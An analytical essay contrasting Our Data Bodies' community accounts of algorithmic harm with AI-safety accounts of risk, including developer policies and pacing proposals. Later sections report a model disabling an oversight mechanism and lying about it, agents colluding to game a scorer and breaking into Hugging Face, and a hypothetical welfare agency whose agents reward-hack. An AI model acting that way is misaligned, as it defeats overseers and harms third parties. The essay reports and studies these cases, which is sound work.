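Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, at New York University. Its clearest connection to Our Data Bodies is through *Automating Inequality*, a book by project member Eubanks. The book covers automated decisions about welfare eligibility in Indiana, the housing queue in Los Angeles and a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Eubanks wrote it from her own investigations, so researchers who cite it are not necessarily using the project's interviews or ideas.

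Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) cite Eubanks's book twice in *AI Now Report 2018*, along with her article for the *Guardian*. They draw on her account of Allegheny County, where the risk score relied too heavily on data about poor families and exposed them to more frequent investigation. Families who use public services leave more records that such a model can use than families who can pay for private help. This resembles the early stages of the cycle that Our Data Bodies described.

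The paper also uses the book to argue that agencies adopt automated decision systems to avoid or obscure problems they lack the money to solve. But it never names Our Data Bodies. The evidence for a link is a citation of one member's separate work, so the link is weaker than the overlap in subject matter might suggest.

Much of their evidence comes from court cases. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week until 2016, when a state assessor used a new algorithm that cut her to 32 hours without an explanation. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost care, and a court ruled against the program. Like Mika, Dobbs depended on the service, so a way to contest the result before she lost care would have helped her more than a right to refuse the assessment.

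AI Now recommended something close to collective refusal. In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues wrote that communities should have "the right to reject" facial recognition in both public and private settings. Gangadharan made her argument for refusal later, in the 2019 talk and article, so neither can have been the source. Whittaker and colleagues discuss calls for a ban by the scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger and by Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. AI Now's April 2018 framework for assessing public algorithms had also given communities a chance to reject a system before an agency adopted it.

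One of AI Now's examples shows where its approach differed from Gangadharan's. Boston used an algorithm to redesign school start times, partly so that teenagers could sleep later and the city could save money on buses. Parents with children at two schools would have had to manage very different schedules, which would have been hardest for those in inflexible jobs. After a public backlash, the city never put the plan into effect and the superintendent resigned. Whittaker and colleagues thought the city might have avoided the conflict by involving these parents earlier. Gangadharan would be more likely to see the backlash itself as worth protecting. Earlier consultation would probably have produced a better timetable, but parents would have had less reason to trust it if they couldn't also stop the plan.

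AI Now paid more attention to organized opposition the following year. The *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe et al., 2019) examined campaigns by tenants against facial recognition in housing and by activists and students against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. Crawford and Whittaker also spoke about a movement from "AI bias" to justice at the institute's annual symposium (AI Now Institute, *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI*, 2019). This was close to Gangadharan's position, but AI Now had already called for a shift from fairness to justice in its 2018 report. The two groups seem to have developed similar criticisms in parallel.

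### CRAFT and the academic conference on fairness

In 2020, Gangadharan and the computer scientist Seda Gürses helped to lead a new track at FAccT, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, then called FAT*. The track was named CRAFT, short for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency. It made room for workshops, panels and other formats alongside the main program of peer-reviewed papers, so that organizers and people affected by algorithms could take part without writing a technical paper.

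Our Data Bodies and the conference shared a person who had some power over the event, which is a stronger link than a speaking invitation. CRAFT also resembles community-centered research, because it let people outside the field help decide which questions mattered. However, Gürses had long held her own criticisms of how computer scientists approach privacy and fairness, so the track can't be attributed to Our Data Bodies alone. The conference kept CRAFT in later years, which gave critics a regular place on the program, although researchers could still attend only the paper sessions and leave their work unchanged.

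### Citations, reading lists and borrowed methods

Urban and colleagues used the project's findings to make an argument, but many other references only direct readers to its work. CSULB's resource list *Behind the Screens 2021 Resources* (2021) names the project near AI Now and Data for Black Lives. The Social Science Research Council, which gave Petty her later fellowship, has a catalog entry for the workbook by Gangadharan and colleagues. These listings make the project easier to find, but they don't show that anyone has tested its account of harm or applied its methods.

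*Intro to Workshop References* (2025), a reading list from the LA County Department of Arts and Culture, includes three of the project's publications: the workbook, a report called *From Paranoia to Power*, and *Tracked and Targeted*, which is about worker surveillance at Amazon. The project appears to have posted *Tracked and Targeted* around January 2024, so Our Data Bodies continued to produce material well after the original interviews and extended its work to warehouses and delivery routes. The list doesn't show whether workshop participants used any of these publications.

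Academic citations are also a poor measure of the influence of a workbook written for community groups. A facilitator who copies an activity for a library meeting has adopted the project's method but probably won't publish anything about it, while a scholar can cite the workbook without running any of its exercises. To find out how far the methods spread, researchers would need to ask people who attended the trainings which activities they still use, what they changed, and whether their groups went on to challenge a data-driven system.

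## Community accounts of harm and AI-safety accounts of risk

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems, chiefly harm caused by misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Its researchers mainly study the most advanced models. The people Our Data Bodies interviewed talked about background checks, debt records and annual reviews.

Petty discussed ChatGPT, which interests both groups, in an interview with Ever Bussey of the Social Science Research Council, *Creating a Culture of Consent for Our Digital Future* (2024). She objected to marketing that presents it as an autonomous system that makes mistakes by itself. She thought this made it harder to hold anyone accountable, and warned policymakers against believing in "some rogue technology out here lying to everybody" without any human contribution. The interview is about consent, surveillance and regulation, and Petty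 doesn't discuss research on loss of control. She and the safety researchers weren't answering each other, so the contrast comes from comparing their work.

### Harm, evidence and cause

Our Data Bodies wants the people affected to help decide what counts as harm, whereas in AI safety experts and developers usually decide. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and civil society groups reviewed it. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. They left the wider effects to other bodies, such as a UN scientific panel.

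Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, limits its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to catastrophic risks, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." It deals with other risks elsewhere, which is a reasonable way to keep one policy focused. Still, a housing authority could unfairly evict a great many people, and the harm would fall far short of that definition.

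The project's evidence comes from people describing what has already happened to them. Safety researchers often study harms that haven't happened yet, so they rely more on laboratory tests, forecasts and theory. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Other researchers can repeat a test like this, which they can't do with Jill's years of looking for permanent work. But the test was staged, unlike Jill's experience, and a model may behave differently in an office.

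Both groups also depend on information that institutions are reluctant to share. Los Angeles told staff not to volunteer housing scores, and AI developers keep much of their training data and internal testing private. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is milder for Mika's annual review, because it was already causing harm when Mika described it.

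Our Data Bodies looks first at institutions and their policies for the causes of harm, while safety researchers tend to look first at the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allows it. The tendency could come from misalignment, a conflict between a model's behavior and what people intend.

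Petty's complaint about "rogue technology" is a fair warning about this way of talking. But explaining why a model misbehaved needn't excuse the company that released it, just as a vet can explain why a dog bit someone without excusing the owner. People also decide what a system can access and what it is allowed to do. Bengio and colleagues add that companies may spend too little on safety when others bear the harm, which brings their argument closer to the project's view of institutions.

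Both groups care about present harm. Petty's biggest worry after surveillance was fraud against older people, including fraud that uses deepfakes and copied voices. Bengio and colleagues also treat AI-assisted scams as a present harm, though they found little systematic data on how common these are. The groups differ more sharply over scale. The project looks for harm that builds up in one person's life, while safety researchers look for harm so large that society might not recover.

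### A benefits system that works as intended

A benefits agency might review every claimant once a year and stop paying anyone with more than $2,000 in savings. Even if its software made no mistakes and treated every group alike, a claimant saving for a car to get to a better job would lose her benefits before she could buy it. She would then spend the money on rent and apply again.

Our Data Bodies interviewers would probably find this problem quickly, because claimants would describe it. They would find it harder to work out how many people would otherwise have left benefits. The rule may also be much more to blame than the software, as with Mika's annual review.

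A developer's safety framework would probably not cover the savings trap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm," and OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The savings trap is plausible, measurable, and severe for the people in it, but it isn't new and doesn't come from anything an advanced model can do.

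Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, to include conflict with the intentions of "specific communities" or of society as a whole. Under this definition, the software could be aligned with the agency but misaligned with its claimants. The definition is useful for describing the problem, but it doesn't settle whose intentions should take priority. A safety researcher would help these claimants more by lobbying for a higher savings limit than by retraining the software.

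### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reported in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack, and the most common goal in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

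Safety researchers already called this kind of behavior "reward hacking," in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what its developers wanted. But Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, had judged that agents couldn't yet operate on their own for the long periods that loss of control would require. That judgment looks dated now that agents have kept up a shared effort for days. The incident still falls well short of loss of control as they define it, in which people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.

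Community interviews could not have uncovered any of this. The investigators needed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity and the expertise to interpret them. An approach that starts from people's experiences has little evidence to use until someone is harmed, and by then it may be too late to prevent the damage.

The project's questions about power are still useful here. People who kept their work on Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to leave out how well its safeguards worked and how far the break-in went. METR, which took no payment, wants future investigations to go further and cover which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Petty would presumably also want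 to know who approved the test and what they knew about the risks.

### A welfare agency run by agents

Suppose a future welfare agency hands most of its work to AI agents. They interview claimants, fetch records, decide cases and answer appeals, and the few remaining staff can't check the agents' work. The agency rewards the agents for closing cases quickly. Many claimants give up when they have to send the same form twice, so the agents learn to ask for it again, and the agency's figures improve.

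This would be reward hacking, which a safety researcher would know to look for. Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to worry about this setting, where the agents would have access to sensitive records and permission to cut off someone's income. They concentrate on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, but the agency could also suffer from the "passive" kind, which they discuss less. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any resistance from the system.

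Anthropic expects that its concern about sabotage by misaligned AI may one day extend to systems in government. That concern would cover only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, which producing thousands of unnecessary forms would not do.

Claimants would notice the forms first. An interviewer who heard the same story from thirty people in one neighborhood would have good reason to suspect a pattern, though she couldn't tell whether it came from a policy, a bug or something the agents had learned. Someone with access to the agents' records might find the cause, but without those stories might not know where to look.

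A right to refuse would be of limited help without staff to handle the cases of people who refuse. Once an agency has lost its experienced caseworkers, a claimant who asks for a human may get someone who only reads out the AI agents' decision. To keep refusal possible, the agency would have to pay for staff who can decide a case from scratch, even in years when few people ask for them.

### The dispute over present and future harm

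Some critics think AI safety takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument." On this view, marginalized people have to wait for fair treatment while researchers deal with speculative risks.

The claim about money is hard to prove, because a foundation that stopped funding research on rogue AI might spend the money on malaria nets rather than on support for tenants in Charlotte. There is better evidence that attention has shifted. Roytburg and Miller complained that the 2025 international report largely neglected bias and fairness, and the 2026 edition then left bias out of its scope. One report can't cover everything, and the omission may matter little if the UN panel does its part well. But a government that reads only the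 safety report will learn little about the harms that Our Data Bodies studied.

Safety researchers can reply that there is now evidence for severe risks and that these risks would affect everyone. The evidence is stronger than it was. One of the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But agents that break into a company to cheat on a test don't prove that later ones will permanently escape human control, and experts still disagree widely about how likely that is.

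The second half of the reply is stronger. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, it would reach poor neighborhoods too, where people would probably have fewer ways to protect themselves. They therefore have a strong interest in AI safety, which is also a reason to give them a say in it.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the opposite complaint, that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling engineers what to build. This doesn't fit the project's allies in Los Angeles very well, since the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition made a clear request that the police end Operation LASER.

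Some researchers have tried to connect the two concerns. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who helped write the 2026 international report, distinguishes a sudden AI catastrophe from one that builds up as many smaller harms weaken society. She and Balint Gyevnar have also argued that AI safety is a broad field, much of which already deals with practical problems in current systems. If risk can accumulate, safety researchers have a reason to care about the project's cycle of records and hardship, but the link to catastrophe is speculative, since governments have treated poor people badly for centuries without collapsing. The effect of the annual review on Mika is a better reason to change it than the risk of catastrophe.

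Concentrated power is more promising common ground. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the international report's chair worried that AI could help companies create monopolies and politicians hold on to power, and he thought these issues got too little attention. Gangadharan would probably agree, since she objects to leaving the important choices about technology to elites, but she would also want the public to be able to refuse.

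### How far the two fields work together

Roytburg and Miller also measured collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences, including FAccT, between 2020 and 2025. They mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Chains of co-authors also connected the two fields less often than expected by chance. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels.

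These figures suggest a real divide, but other details make it look less stark. About 51 percent of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, although a single keyword was enough to count. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields, which would suggest that contact depends on very few people. Most of this concentration has little to do with the split between safety and ethics, however, since the figure was still about 53 percent when the labels were shuffled.

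Co-authorship is a narrow measure too. Researchers can read and cite people they never write with, and the study doesn't count citations. It also covers only conference proceedings, so a safety researcher could have learned a great deal from the Our Data Bodies workbook without that appearing in the data.

### Refusal, pauses and deployment limits

A tenant who refuses an annual review can rely on her own experience as evidence, but she has almost no power to make the housing authority accept her refusal. AI developers can stop their own systems much more easily, but it is harder to know whether they will.

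Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive as saying it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a leader of the rewrite pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but acknowledged that it had given people a different impression.

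Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in limited circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but the promise lapses if the company stops believing it has a significant lead. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers already pose. Outside reviewers can only comment. They must be experts in testing for dangerous AI capabilities, but they don't have to include anyone likely to be harmed.

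Individual refusal and a pause by one company are weak for similar reasons. A tenant who refuses alone may lose her home while the reviews continue for everyone else, and a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem. A company can withstand its loss more easily than a tenant can, but both have a reason to organize.

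In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement called this "pacing the frontier." *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the phrase as controlling when developers in one country, or around the world, build AI above a given capability level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). Leicht objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody has worked out what pacing means in practice, and calls for enforcement mechanisms before policymakers adopt a flawed version.

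A law slowing AI development could bind every developer in a country, so it would be far more powerful than a tenant's refusal or a company's promise. It might also be popular, since *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But officials and technical experts would probably decide when to slow down, using evidence about the most capable models. The law wouldn't affect the housing survey in Los Angeles or the conviction that followed Jill, because neither depends on advanced AI.

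In her interview with Bussey, Petty wanted agencies to enforce existing civil rights and consumer protections, which would reach more of these harms. She gave as a "solid example" the Federal Trade Commission's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which barred the company from using facial recognition. The commission made that decision rather than the shoppers, but it didn't require them to show that the cameras threatened a global catastrophe.
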